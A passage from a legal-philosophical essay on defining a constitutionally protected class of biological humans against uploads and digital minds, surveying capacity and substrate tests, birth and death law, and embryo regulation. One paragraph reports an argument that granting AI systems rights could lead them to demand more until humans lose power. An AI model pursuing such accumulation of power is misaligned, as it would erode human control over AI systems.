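A common reply is that the law often draws arbitrary lines. People don't suddenly become wiser at eighteen, but elections need a voting age, and seventeen or nineteen would also have worked. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made the general argument in a 1928 dissent at the US Supreme Court. He wrote that where there has to be a line and logic can't fix its exact position, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is very wide of any reasonable mark.

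I think this answers the complaint that a fifty per cent rule is arbitrary, but it doesn't make the rule safe.

People gain the right to vote when they reach the voting age, so a seventeen-year-old only has to wait. A person whose brain was gradually replaced would cross the substrate line and permanently lose protections such as the right to life. Holmes's argument also depends on deference to the legislature, which would let a hostile majority set the line at any number within a wide range.

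### Three versions of the capacity test

A capacity test asks what a being can do or experience, so it does not depend on percentages of tissue. Its oldest well-known version comes from John Locke, who in 1694 defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that "can consider itself as itself" at different times and places. A looser version requires only consciousness, meaning that the being has some subjective experience. A stricter one, associated with Immanuel Kant, requires rational agency, the ability to choose goals and act for reasons, including moral ones.

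Locke distinguished the "person" he was defining from a "man", meaning a human being. He thought people would still call a reasoning, philosophising parrot a parrot, and would call a creature of their own shape a man even if it had no more reason than a cat. A class of biological humans resembles Locke's "man" more than his "person".

Existing law does not test people's abilities either. Boyle notes that someone who can't speak, plan or think is still a person in law.

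Capacity tests have two standard failures. The first is that they exclude people who plainly need protection. Children usually start to recognise themselves in a mirror in their second year, so a newborn would fail Locke's test, as would many people with severe cognitive disabilities or advanced dementia. A test that required only consciousness would include most of these people, but it would still exclude a patient in a deep coma and would probably include dogs and pigs.

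Capacity tests also fail because they let in digital minds. A faithful upload would reason about itself as well as the original person did. Several legal scholars think the law should be open to such minds. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that the law recognises natural persons because of facts about their nature, such as their dignity, and that it should treat some sufficiently advanced and distinct AI systems as persons too. Lawrence and Brazier (2018), in *Legally Human?*, find a strong case for giving any new being with humanlike reason and self-awareness the same basic rights to life, liberty and freedom from inhumane treatment. Those arguments concern who should have rights at all. If the same reasoning decided who belonged to a class meant to protect people from a digital majority, the digital majority would qualify for it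 too.

Consciousness is also very hard to prove. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) expects AI systems to emerge that might be persons or might fall far short, with no way to tell which. Giving them full rights could sacrifice human interests for things that have no interests of their own, and refusing could wrong them terribly. A court applying a capacity test would face this dilemma with every new kind of system.

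A hostile majority could also raise the required level of reasoning until ordinary people failed, or set a maximum that enhanced people would exceed. Lawrence and Brazier discuss philosopher Nicholas Agar's view that radically enhanced people would be too different from us to deserve the name "human". They point out that if the law followed this view, such people might lose protection against murder and even become property. Enhancement happens in stages, so the law would have no obvious point at which to apply the rule.

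### Repairs for infants and disabled people

Philosophers have tried to keep the link between moral status and ability without excluding infants. In *The Basis of Human Moral Status* (2010), S. Matthew Liao proposes that having the genetic basis for moral agency is enough to give a being rights. Newborns have this basis before they can act morally, and so do most people with severe cognitive disabilities, even though injury, illness or other genes disrupted their development.

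An upload has no working genome, so it would not meet Liao's condition. But he treats the condition as sufficient, not necessary, so an upload could still claim rights on other grounds. In 2020 he suggested that an AI with the *physical* basis for moral agency would also have rights, which would clearly favour uploads. A drafter could exclude uploads by requiring human genes, but that would be very close to a species test. The re-embodied upload would pass it, since the cells of its new body contain a human genome.

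In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan tries to fix the capacity test by also considering what a being could have been. A person with a severe cognitive disability could have developed ordinary abilities if one gene or one event before birth had been different, whereas no such small change would have given a mouse those abilities. Kagan thinks this raises the person's moral status above that of an animal with similar abilities, and that an infant's potential raises its status too. But he believes status comes in degrees, so his approach doesn't guarantee a disabled person the same rights as everybody else.

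Kagan's repair would matter only for damaged uploads, since working ones already have the required abilities. An upload that couldn't reason because its file was corrupted would also gain status, because it could have been a person if the file had been intact. The repair might extend to much other software, since programs are far easier to change than brains. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) try to limit this kind of claim. They say a boulder does not have the potential to be a superintelligence merely because some technology could turn it into one. But they think an AI that needs only a safety limit removed has more potential than one that needs far more hardware.

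Both repairs therefore help people whom a capacity test wrongly leaves out, and neither keeps digital minds out.

### Whether the substrate matters

The main objection to a substrate rule is that the material a mind runs on may not matter morally. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively endorse substrate independence, the view that a mind can run on many kinds of material if the right computations take place. On this view, a sufficiently accurate upload would be conscious. They tentatively infer that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. They also suggest that how such beings came into existence makes no difference to their status, which counts against descent tests too.

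Their position still leaves some room for a protected class. They write that beings of equal status may need different treatment, and that the law might limit the political power of minds copied illegally in large numbers. A constitution could therefore accept substrate independence and still reserve some powers for biological humans, on the ground that digital minds multiply quickly.

Some writers reject the thesis. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can have or lack rights. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, draws the line at living organisms, because software can be copied, reset and run again, while an organism changes irreversibly and has no backup. This difference is clear but concerns copying more than material. A person whose brain had become entirely artificial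 might also have a backup, and so lose the feature that Belrose values.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reach a similar conclusion about today's AI on different grounds. They argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strong positive and negative feelings. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. Even if these systems were conscious, they argue, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because they increasingly work in swarms rather than as separate individuals. They also warn that granting AI almost any rights would lead to demands for more, until humans lost power.

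This argument supports a capacity test rather than a substrate rule. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel writes that it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because of "silicon". An upload that reproduced a whole human brain might have the unified, lasting and emotional consciousness that the paper requires. Hoel and Aguirre also recommend building AI systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If developers complied, a consciousness test would exclude those systems, but the recommendation could hardly apply to uploads, whose purpose is to preserve a person's mind.

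### The four tests compared

The table applies each test to the seven cases. The substrate column assumes a threshold of half the neurons unless it mentions another measure, and the capacity column assumes that accurate artificial copies of a brain are conscious.

| Test case | Descent | Species | Substrate | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited child | In | In, unless its lineage becomes a new species | In | Newborn is out, unless consciousness is enough |
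| Implant user | In | In | In, but could fail on mental function | In |
| Gradually replaced brain | In | In, but open to dispute | Out after the threshold | In |
| Upload | Out, if derivation requires eggs, sperm or cloned cells | Out | Out | In |
| Re-embodied upload | In, if clones count | Probably in | In | In |
| Remotely run body | In | In | In by weight or neurons, out by control | Depends on whose mind counts |
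| Human-animal chimera | Out, if the law requires a whole human organism | Out | In, if most of its neurons are human | Out, unless consciousness is enough |

The descent test mostly includes too much, such as a body that a digital mind controls, though it could exclude a child with a machine-assembled genome. The species test has the same weaknesses and could also exclude edited lineages. The substrate test excludes people with replaced brains and may include chimeras. The capacity test has the most serious errors in both directions, because it excludes newborns and includes unlimited numbers of digital minds.

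The re-embodied upload can pass all four tests. It is less of a threat than an ordinary upload as long as each copy needs a human body, because growing a body takes far longer than copying a file.

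## How existing law fixes where a human life begins and ends

If protected status belongs to a living human body, that status needs a defined start and end. Courts have been defining both for centuries, mostly in cases about killing and inheritance. Nearly all legal systems set the start at birth and the end at death, but lawyers still argue about what counts as either.

### The born-alive rule

In English law and the systems that grew out of it, a child becomes a person on being born alive, which means leaving its mother's body completely and then showing some sign of life, however briefly. The judge Edward Coke gave the rule its classic form in the seventeenth century. If a beating kills a child in the womb, it is not murder, but if the child is born alive and then dies of the same injury, it is murder. *Challenging the 'Born Alive' Threshold* (Romanis, 2019) explains that birth was a practical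 marker because, before modern medicine, nobody could be certain that a woman was pregnant, or that the fetus was alive, until the child was born.

Countries differ on what proves that a child was born alive. In 1874 an English judge told a jury to ask whether the child had breathed through its own lungs, without relying at all on its connection with its mother to stay alive, and another English judge used almost the same words more than a century later. The test in the US federal Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002 is easier to satisfy. Once the infant is completely outside the mother, a breath, a heartbeat, a pulsing umbilical cord or a definite voluntary movement is enough. Under the same act, the words "person" and "human being" in federal statutes include every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive, but the act leaves open who else they include.

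A child born alive gains all the rights of a person at once. A newborn can own property, sue through an adult and be the victim of murder, none of which is true of a stillborn child. These rights can also cover events before birth. A child born alive can sue over an injury it suffered in the womb, and in many countries it can inherit from a father who died during the pregnancy.

In *Attorney General's Reference No 3 of 1994* (1997), the House of Lords considered the case of a man who stabbed a woman about 24 weeks pregnant with his child. She recovered but went into labour 17 days later. The baby lived for 121 days, then died because her lungs had not developed properly. Because she was born alive, the stabbing could count as the cause of a person's death, although she was not yet a person when it happened. There could have been no homicide if she had been stillborn.

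The Lords still ruled out murder. English law can transfer an intention to harm one person to another person who is harmed by accident, but here the court would have had to transfer it twice, from the mother to the fetus and then from the fetus to the child. Manslaughter was possible because it requires only an unlawful act that puts somebody in danger and causes a death.

A lower court had allowed a murder charge by treating the fetus as part of the mother, like an arm or a leg. Lord Mustill disagreed. He called the fetus "a unique organism", neither a person nor a part of the mother, and said that rules made for independent beings were bound to mislead when applied to it. Judges might use the same reasoning for an upload, which fits no better into the existing categories.

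### When the law tested for human shape

For much of its history, English law required more than a live birth for someone to count as a child or an heir. Sharpe (2007), in *Foucault's Monsters, the Abnormal Individual and the Challenge of English Law*, traces the legal category of "monster" to the thirteenth century. The treatise known as Bracton did not count a monster among a woman's children, though a child with six fingers or twisted limbs still counted. Britton, a slightly later treatise, excluded anyone born with three hands or three feet from inheriting. In the 1760s, William Blackstone's *Commentaries* still denied "inheritable blood" to a monster that lacked human shape and resembled an animal in any part, though a deformed child of human shape could inherit.

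The Court of Appeal in London rejected this tradition in *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), decided in September 2000. The judges called the twins Jodie and Mary. Mary's brain, heart and lungs were practically useless, and she lived only because Jodie's heart pumped blood through both of them. Separating them would kill Mary at once, but without surgery both would probably die within months.

The judges refused to find that Mary was not a person, although that would have made it easy to justify the operation to separate her from her conjoined twin, Jodie. Lord Justice Ward called the old idea of monstrous births repugnant, and Lord Justice Brooke held that the law of murder protected Mary and that her right to life was equal to her sister's. The judges still allowed the operation, mainly because Mary was bound to die soon and her dependence was killing Jodie.

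In the ruling, Brooke accepted a lawyer's submission that a living newborn might fall outside the definition of a murder victim in "the most extreme cases", but Mary's case was not one of them. A hostile court could try to widen that exception.

Until this century, article 30 of Spain's 1889 Civil Code treated a fetus as born, for civil purposes, only if it had a human figure and lived for 24 hours entirely separated from its mother. Florensa i Tomàs (2012), in *La modificación del criterio de adquisición de la personalidad civil*, explains that the purpose was to control inheritance. Suppose a man died without a will while his wife was pregnant, and the baby then lived for an hour. If the baby counted as a person, it would inherit from its father, and the mother would then inherit from the baby. Under the 24-hour rule, the estate could instead go to the man's parents.

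A rule written for rare property disputes thus decided whether a child had ever legally existed. When a baby died on its first day, officials recorded it in a file of miscarriages and abortions. Spain had 281 such deaths in 2010. International treaties had already secured some personal rights for these children, and in July 2010 Catalonia passed a law recognising legal personality from birth. The Spanish parliament followed with a new article 30, in force since 23 July 2011, under which personality requires only a live birth and complete separation from the mother.

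### Rules that protect embryos

Some laws protect life from an earlier point. The American Convention on Human Rights, which most Latin American countries have joined, protects the right to life "in general, from the moment of conception". Costa Rica's constitutional court relied on this kind of protection in 2000 when it banned IVF, which normally involves losing some embryos. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against the ban in 2012, in *Artavia Murillo v Costa Rica*. It held that conception happens when an embryo implants in the womb, about a week after fertilisation, so an embryo in a laboratory dish was not a person under the convention. The court also read "in general" as allowing protection to increase as the pregnancy advances. Under this ruling, the convention's protection starts later than many of its supporters had assumed.

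The European Convention on Human Rights protects "everyone's" right to life but does not define when that right begins. In 1991 a doctor in Lyon confused two patients called Vo and pierced the amniotic sac of one while trying to remove a contraceptive coil she did not have. The patient lost a healthy pregnancy at about five months. An appeal court in Lyon convicted the doctor of unintentional homicide, but the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, overturned the conviction. In *Vo v France* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to life. It left each state to decide, within limits, when that right begins, and declined to decide whether a fetus was a person. A constitution that promised rights to "everyone" might likewise leave its legislature to decide when those rights begin.

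Alabama went furthest in extending legal protection to embryos. In 2020 a hospital patient wandered into the storage room of a fertility clinic in Mobile and dropped some frozen embryos. The couples who had created them sued under an 1872 statute on the wrongful death of children. In February 2024 the state's Supreme Court held that the statute covered unborn children wherever they were, including frozen embryos in storage. Several clinics immediately stopped offering IVF.

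Less than three weeks later, the legislature gave IVF patients and providers immunity from lawsuits and prosecution when embryos are damaged or die. It did not decide whether an embryo was a child. The law can therefore treat an embryo in an Alabama clinic as a child and still let staff destroy it without penalty. A hostile majority could do the same to adults by leaving everyone in the protected class but granting immunity to the people who harm them.

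Idaho and Utah, two of the states that deny personhood to AI, also protect embryos under their homicide laws. In Idaho, murder includes killing a human embryo, and Utah's homicide law covers an unborn child at any stage. For *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) reviewed the legislative history of both AI laws and questioned legislators. Kalantry concludes that legislators in both states based personhood on human genes, which includes embryos and excludes AI. One objection is that both states also treat companies as persons, though companies have no genes.

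That inconsistency would matter less in a class reserved for biological humans, which would exclude companies. But starting membership at fertilisation would add stored embryos, which probably number more than a million in the United States alone. If the class received seats or money according to its size, a government could change the class's share by making or destroying embryos. A drafter could avoid this by starting membership at birth and protecting embryos under a separate clause.

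### Artificial wombs

Dating the start of a human life from birth assumes that leaving the womb and beginning an independent life happen together. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia reported that they had kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in a bag of artificial amniotic fluid. The youngest were about as developed as a human fetus at 23 weeks. An incubator helps a premature baby breathe and feed, but the lambs did not breathe air; their blood took up oxygen through tubes, as it would have through a placenta.

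Romanis calls a human being in an artificial womb a "gestateling" and argues that present law cannot classify it properly. It has left its mother, so it has been born on the usual test, but it is still developing as a fetus does. It might not count as alive under the 1874 lung test, whereas a heartbeat would be enough under the American act. *Re A* suggests that an English court need not take the lung test literally, because the court treated Mary as alive even though she could not breathe for herself.

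Fetal surgery already makes it hard to define birth in law. In 2016 surgeons in Texas took Lynlee Boemer almost entirely out of her mother's womb for about 20 minutes, removed a tumour and put her back. She was delivered weeks later. If complete removal is birth, she became a person during the operation, and her status once she was back inside is unclear. Romanis objects that doctors could then act in the child's interests against the wishes of the woman whose placenta was keeping it alive. But if removal is not birth, a human being on the operating table has no rights of its own. Romanis therefore wants a test based on more than whether someone is inside or outside a womb.

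Current English statutes describe birth as separation from a mother. This would cause a further problem if a child could grow in a machine from the start, because the child would never have been inside a mother. A hostile court could conclude that the child had never been born and so had never become a person. According to Romanis, most writers on the subject would treat removal from the machine as the birth. A constitution could say so explicitly. The same clause would help a re-embodied upload, whose laboratory-grown body was also never inside a mother.

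### Two standards of death

For most of history, a person was considered dead when the heart and breathing had stopped for good. By the mid-twentieth century, mechanical ventilators could keep oxygen flowing to a body whose brain had been destroyed. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed criteria for declaring such patients dead. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, built on the idea in the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which it approved in 1980 and a presidential commission recommended in 1981. Every state has adopted some form of it.

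Under the act, a person is dead who has suffered either of the following:

1. irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions; or
2. irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem.

The act requires doctors to determine death by "accepted medical standards" but does not list them. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) describes the steps the American Academy of Neurology recommends for determining brain death. Doctors establish what injured the brain and rule out drugs, low body temperature and other conditions that can look like brain death. They check that the patient does not respond to pain and has no brain-stem reflexes. Finally, they disconnect the ventilator to see whether rising carbon dioxide in the blood makes the patient try to breathe.

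None of this tests the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that controls some hormones and the body's water balance. Estimates of the share of patients who still have some function there after being declared brain dead range from 9% to 90%. On a literal reading of the act, those patients are alive. Fitzsimmons and colleagues accept that reading and want better tests. They also found that practice often falls short of the existing guidelines. In one training simulation, fewer than half of the young doctors noticed that the mannequin was breathing during the breathing test.

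The neurologist Ariane Lewis would change the law instead, partly because medicine has no established way to measure whether the brain has stopped releasing hormones. She reviewed comments from 41 medical, transplant and advocacy organisations and found that 34 favoured revising the act (NYU Langone Health, 2023). They disagreed about how to revise it, and some religious and patient groups rejected brain death altogether. The Uniform Law Commission suspended its work on revising it in September 2023.

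Besides hormones, the disagreement concerned an assumption underlying the original act. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on an article in the Hastings Center Report's last issue of 2025, the act assumed that a body soon fails once the brain no longer coordinates it. During the revision it became clear that bodies can survive for years after a diagnosis of brain death. In 2025 doctors in Georgia kept a brain-dead woman's body on a ventilator for about four months until they could deliver her son. The commentary treats the revision as abandoned, and the 1980 wording was still the model at the start of 2026.

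The act has not changed, but in 2023 the Academy replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" in its guidelines. "Permanent" means that function will not return by itself and doctors will not try to restore it. Nevada's statute adopts the Academy's guidelines as the accepted standard, so a professional body can change who is legally dead there without a vote in the legislature. If protected status ends at death, a change to the guidelines can also change when a person loses that status.

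### The girl with two death certificates

In December 2013 Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old from Oakland, California, bled heavily after throat surgery for sleep apnoea, and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it but declared her brain-dead three days after the operation. A court-appointed neurologist agreed, and the county issued a death certificate. Her mother, a Christian, believed Jahi was alive as long as her heart was beating.

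In January 2014 Jahi McMath's family moved her to New Jersey, the only state where doctors may not declare brain death if doing so would conflict with the patient's religious beliefs. There she was legally alive, and public health insurance paid for her care. Over the next few years she went through puberty. The neurologist Alan Shewmon concluded from videos that she sometimes moved when her family asked her to, though other neurologists doubted it. She died after abdominal complications in June 2018, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate, dated four and a half years after the first.

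Her status also affected a malpractice claim. In California, a dead child's family could recover at most $250,000 for their loss, plus certain expenses, while a living patient could claim the cost of lifelong care. In 2017 a judge allowed the family to try to prove that she was alive, but she died before the trial.

Fitzsimmons and colleagues cite the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope's view that Jahi's doctors followed the guidelines properly and that the guidelines were the problem. But her status in New Jersey depended on her religion and her address, not on any finding about her brain. In a federation that protected biological humans, a person could likewise lose that protection by crossing a state line unless the constitution set a single definition of death.

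### A scan that destroys the brain

Under present law, nobody survives a destructive brain scan, because the person either died before the brain was preserved or is killed by the procedure. In 2018 the American company Nectome hoped to use California's assisted-dying law to preserve the brains of terminally ill customers, starting while they were still alive. Elsewhere, anyone who did this would risk a murder charge, to which the customer's consent is generally no defence.

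An upload's lawyer could argue that the functions of the brain have not ceased, because they continue on a computer. The argument has two weaknesses. First, the act refers to the functions of a brain, and the upload's original brain has been cut into slices. Second, meeting either of the act's two standards is enough, so a body whose circulation has irreversibly stopped is dead regardless of what happened to the mind.

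Death ends a person's marriage and constitutional rights, and their property passes to their heirs. An upload of that person starts without any of these. The born-alive rule cannot give it rights of its own, because it was not born. Unless a legislature made uploads legal persons, the upload could not inherit under the person's will, and the files that make it up might belong to the estate.

Courts sometimes cancel a declaration of death when a missing person turns up, but they do so to correct a mistake, and here there was none. Even mistakes can be hard to undo. In 2013 an Ohio judge told Donald Miller, who was in the courtroom, that he would remain legally dead because the three-year limit for reversing a death ruling had passed.

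An upload might claim to be someone who was alive on the date fixed by a descent test. Under existing law that claim fails because the natural person has died, and a court does not need a theory of personal identity to reject it. But this result depends on ordinary statutes, which a digital majority could amend so that nobody was legally dead while an accurate emulation of their brain was running. Every upload would then keep the status of the person who was scanned. A constitution that protected biological humans would therefore have to define the end of a life as well as its beginning.

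The definition would need care, because a hostile court could also use the brain standard against the person with the gradually replaced brain. Once her last neuron was gone, the court could find that all functions of her entire brain had irreversibly ceased and declare her dead while she protested. Doctors following current practice would not declare her dead, since she would respond to pain and breathe without a ventilator. She could also point to patients with artificial hearts, who are considered alive because their blood still circulates, even though surgeons have removed their natural hearts. A drafter could protect her by providing that nobody is dead while their body is breathing and responding, whatever their brain is made of.

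### A scan that leaves the brain intact

If the scan did no harm, neither standard of death would apply. The person who was scanned would keep their name, property, marriage and place in the protected class, and the upload would be a newcomer. Its claim to be the same person would also be much weaker in court, because the original could testify.

The same would be true if the scan required technicians to stop the brain temporarily. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient and halt the circulation until the brain shows no electrical activity. These patients are not dead, because the loss is reversible.

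When the original person died, their legal status would end with their body. The upload would gain nothing from having existed before the death, since it could hardly claim that the death had turned it into a person from whom it had been separate for years.

The difficulty would arise before that, if the original lost the ability to make decisions. Suppose a woman has a severe stroke ten years after her scan. She is alive in law even if she never wakes, and like Mary she has the same right to life as anyone else. Her upload might tell the doctors that she would want them to stop treatment, and it might know her earlier wishes better than her family does. Present law could admit the upload's statements as evidence of those wishes, but would give the upload no authority to decide for her. A legislature that let uploads make such decisions would give digital minds the power to end the lives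 of people in the protected class.

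## Which organisms count as human in biotechnology law

Courts that treat birth as the start of a human life can assume that whatever a woman gives birth to is human. Laboratories now make cells and embryos that are less obviously human, so laws on patents and embryo research have had to address which of them count. Lawmakers have tried leaving "human" undefined, asking what an organism could become, listing the mixtures that count, and setting a time limit. Nearly all of these rules apply only up to the embryo stage, but they show how a legal definition of "human" works when technology changes.

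### An undefined term in US patent law

Since 2011 a US statute has barred patents on any claim "directed to or encompassing a human organism". A claim is the part of a patent that states what the inventor wants to control. A patent on an organism lets its holder stop other people from making, using or selling the organism, normally until 20 years after the application, but it does not make the holder the organism's owner.

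The statute does not define "human organism". USPTO's *2105 Patent Eligible Subject Matter* (2019) tells patent examiners to read each claim as broadly as is reasonable and reject it if it covers a human organism. A claim to "a mammal" with a certain altered gene would therefore fail, even if the applicant had worked only with mice. Applicants can usually avoid this by adding "non-human", as the patent office has advised since 1987, when it announced that the Constitution forbids property rights in a human being.

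The biologist Stuart Newman and the activist Jeremy Rifkin tested this policy in 1997. They applied for a patent on embryos and animals that combined human cells with those of mice, pigs, baboons or chimpanzees. They had not made any and did not intend to. They wanted either to win the patent and block everyone else, or to make the patent office explain where it drew the line. The office refused the application about seven years later because it judged that the claims included creatures too close to human. John Doll, a deputy commissioner, admitted that nobody knew what percentage separated humans from non-humans. Newman and Rifkin did not appeal, so no court ruled on the question.

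In 2003 Congressman Dave Weldon proposed the statute's current wording, at first as a condition on the patent office's budget. The industry's trade association, BIO, objected in *New Patent Legislation Sets Dangerous Precedent And Stifles Research* (2003) that the term was undefined and that nobody could tell where something stops being human. It asked whether the ban would cover a mouse with a human gene, or a human organ with chimpanzee DNA.

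Weldon explained what "human organism" meant in speeches that another congressman later put back on the record (Smith 2011, *America Invents Act*). He counted a human with an animal gene as a human organism, but not a mouse with a human gene. The term also covered a hybrid made from human sperm and an animal egg, and an embryo that combined "a comparable number" of human and animal cells. It did not cover stem cells, organs or artificial limbs. These definitions are fairly precise, but Congress left them out of the statute, so a court can treat them as evidence of what the law means or ignore them. Goodman (2017), in *Patenting Frankenstein’s Monster*, complained that the term was still too vague and was holding back work on artificial organs.

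The dispute also matters for edited children, because without the exclusion, editing could have made a child patentable. BIO explained that a person conceived in the ordinary way is a product of nature and can't be patented, but that organisms whose physical characteristics result from human intervention can qualify. The association accepted the office's refusal to patent humans. But Weldon pointed out that, on this reasoning, an embryo altered in a laboratory would remain an invention throughout its life.

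Leaving the term undefined has worked tolerably because patent examiners reject any claim that might include a human. A constitution could likewise tell officials to treat doubtful cases as human, which would help someone whose brain had been gradually replaced. The instruction would have to apply only to living bodies, because otherwise it would also help uploads.

### A test of potential in European patent law

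An EU directive of 1998 bars patents on the industrial or commercial use of human embryos but does not define "embryo". The neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle held a German patent on nerve cells grown from embryonic stem cells, which he hoped would treat diseases such as Parkinson's. Greenpeace challenged the patent, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice.

In *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011) the court held that a human egg becomes an embryo as soon as it is fertilised. It also counted two kinds of unfertilised egg as embryos because it understood that they could begin developing into a human being. These are eggs that have received the nucleus of a body cell, as in cloning, and parthenotes, which are eggs that chemicals or electricity have caused to divide.

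The court was wrong to count parthenotes as embryos, because a human parthenote stops developing early. Certain genes work only when they come from a father. The question returned to the court when International Stem Cell Corporation, a Californian company, sought British patents on cells from parthenotes. In 2014 the judges held that a parthenote is an embryo only if it has the "inherent capacity of developing into a human being", and left national courts to decide this in the light of current scientific knowledge. The court had added parthenotes to the legal category and removed them within about three years, without any amendment to the directive.

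Parthenotes, which develop from unfertilised eggs, could fall within the legal definition of a human embryo again. In 2022 researchers in China reported a mouse born from an unfertilised egg after they edited the chemical marks that control several of its genes. If the same method worked in human eggs, some parthenotes would have the capacity the court described.

The Dutch Embryo Act of 2002 also defines an embryo by its capacity to develop into a human being. The government's explanation of a bill to change this definition, Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Embryowet naar aanleiding van de derde wetsevaluatie* (2025), says such a test must concern the potential of a type of organism, because many individual embryos have defects that would prevent their birth. The test must also distinguish active from passive potential. A fertilised egg can develop by itself in the right surroundings, while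 a skin cell could become a person only if technicians first turned it into something else. By the same reasoning, a file containing a brain scan does not have the potential to be a human being just because a laboratory could write it into a living brain.

People can also deliberately remove an embryo's potential to become a person. The memorandum describes research on doing this by disabling genes. A test of potential would place these embryos outside the law because someone had damaged them. In a constitution, such a test would let a hostile majority exclude people by first removing their potential to develop.

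### A list with a proportion in British law

In 2008 the British Parliament created a category called the "human admixed embryo". It covers:

1. an animal egg or cell whose nucleus someone has replaced with human genetic material;
2. an embryo made from human and animal eggs or sperm;
3. a human embryo to which someone has added animal DNA;
4. a human embryo to which someone has added animal cells;
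5. any other embryo with both human and animal DNA in which the animal DNA "is not predominant".

Scientists may make these embryos under licence, but it is a crime to put one in a woman or an animal.

The first four entries depend on how someone made the embryo, so a court can apply them without calculating percentages of DNA. An embryo of the first kind typically has about 99.9% human DNA, and a single animal cell is enough for an embryo to count as the fourth kind. The last entry, which covers mixtures that Parliament did not foresee, is the only one that uses a proportion.

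Parliament did not say how to measure "predominant". A regulator could count cells, compare DNA or consider which species' genes have more effect on the body. The proportion can also change as an embryo grows, since cells of different species multiply at different rates. An animal embryo with added human cells could therefore enter or leave the category without anyone altering it. If the animal DNA predominates, only the laws on animal research apply.

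The list gives clear answers about known techniques, and its final entry limits the damage from omissions. A drafter could use the same structure to name the seven test cases and add a general rule for anything else. Ministers can amend the five entries by regulation to keep up with science, though they cannot repeal them. Copying this power into a constitution would be dangerous because it would let a government change who is protected without a constitutional amendment.

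### The 14-day limit

Britain and about a dozen other countries bar researchers from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. With a time limit, lawmakers don't have to decide how human an embryo is. An ethics board advising the US government suggested the limit in 1979, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990.

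The number has a basis in biology. At about 15 days, a line called the primitive streak appears, and cells begin to form the layers that will build the body. According to the *Glossary* (2025) of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), an embryo can no longer split into twins after that. Some people therefore argued that a younger embryo, which might still become two people, was not yet an individual. The Warnock committee's members disagreed about the moral status of embryos, but a fixed number of days gave them something precise to agree on.

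For a long time the 14-day limit did not restrict researchers. The Health Council of the Netherlands notes in *The 14-day rule in the Dutch Embryo Act* (2023) that when the country adopted the limit, nobody could keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than a week. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Servick (2021) reported in *Stem cell guidelines open door to more permissive research on human embryos* that the ISSCR had removed culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research that year.

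The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit on embryo research in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator proposed the same limit in late 2024. Progress Educational Trust's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads* explains that the Dutch council found no clear moral threshold before a late stage of development and chose 28 days for practical reasons. Researchers can study later stages using tissue from ended pregnancies, but they know very little about the third and fourth weeks. The Dutch government wants a public dialogue before any change, expected in 2027. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* has asked people to consider different rules as part of a review.

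The 14-day rule looked secure for decades partly because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab long enough to break it, and pressure to double the limit grew soon after somebody could. People might agree just as easily on a definition of biological humans written before the first upload exists, and stop agreeing as soon as it excluded someone.

### Embryo models and the 2025 guidelines

Counting days requires a first day of development, and some embryo-like structures have no obvious one. Stem-cell-based embryo models are made without an egg or sperm, from stem cells that can come from an adult's skin and that organise themselves much as an embryo's cells do. One kind, the blastoid, resembles an embryo five or six days after fertilisation, while other models start at a later stage.

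No current embryo model made from stem cells reproduces all of normal development, according to Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025) in *Stem cell-based embryo models*. But *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* notes that some researchers want one indistinguishable from a fertilised embryo.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) divided stem cell-based embryo models into two groups. Integrated models contained the cells that form the body and those that form the placenta and other supporting tissues. They seemed able to continue developing, so researchers needed approval from a specialised committee to work with them. Non-integrated models lacked some of the supporting tissues, and researchers normally only had to report their work.

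The distinction lasted four years. Clark and colleagues, the working group that recommended dropping it, explain that some models without placental cells had developed in a surprisingly organised way. Similar models made from mouse cells had formed early heart structures and the beginnings of a nervous system. The presence of placental cells was therefore a poor guide to how far a model might develop. Committees also found it increasingly difficult to classify new models. Since August 2025, every three-dimensional model organised like an embryo has needed specialised review and its own time limit.

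The 2025 guidelines, in ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), prohibit five things outright:

- putting a human embryo model in the uterus of a person or animal, or growing it towards viability in an artificial system;
- starting a pregnancy with a cloned human embryo;
- breeding chimeras that might produce human eggs or sperm with each other;
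- putting an embryo that mixes human and animal cells in the uterus of a woman or an ape;
- putting a human embryo in an animal's uterus.

The guidelines do not currently permit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, or with eggs or sperm grown from stem cells. They are not law, but funders and journals use them.

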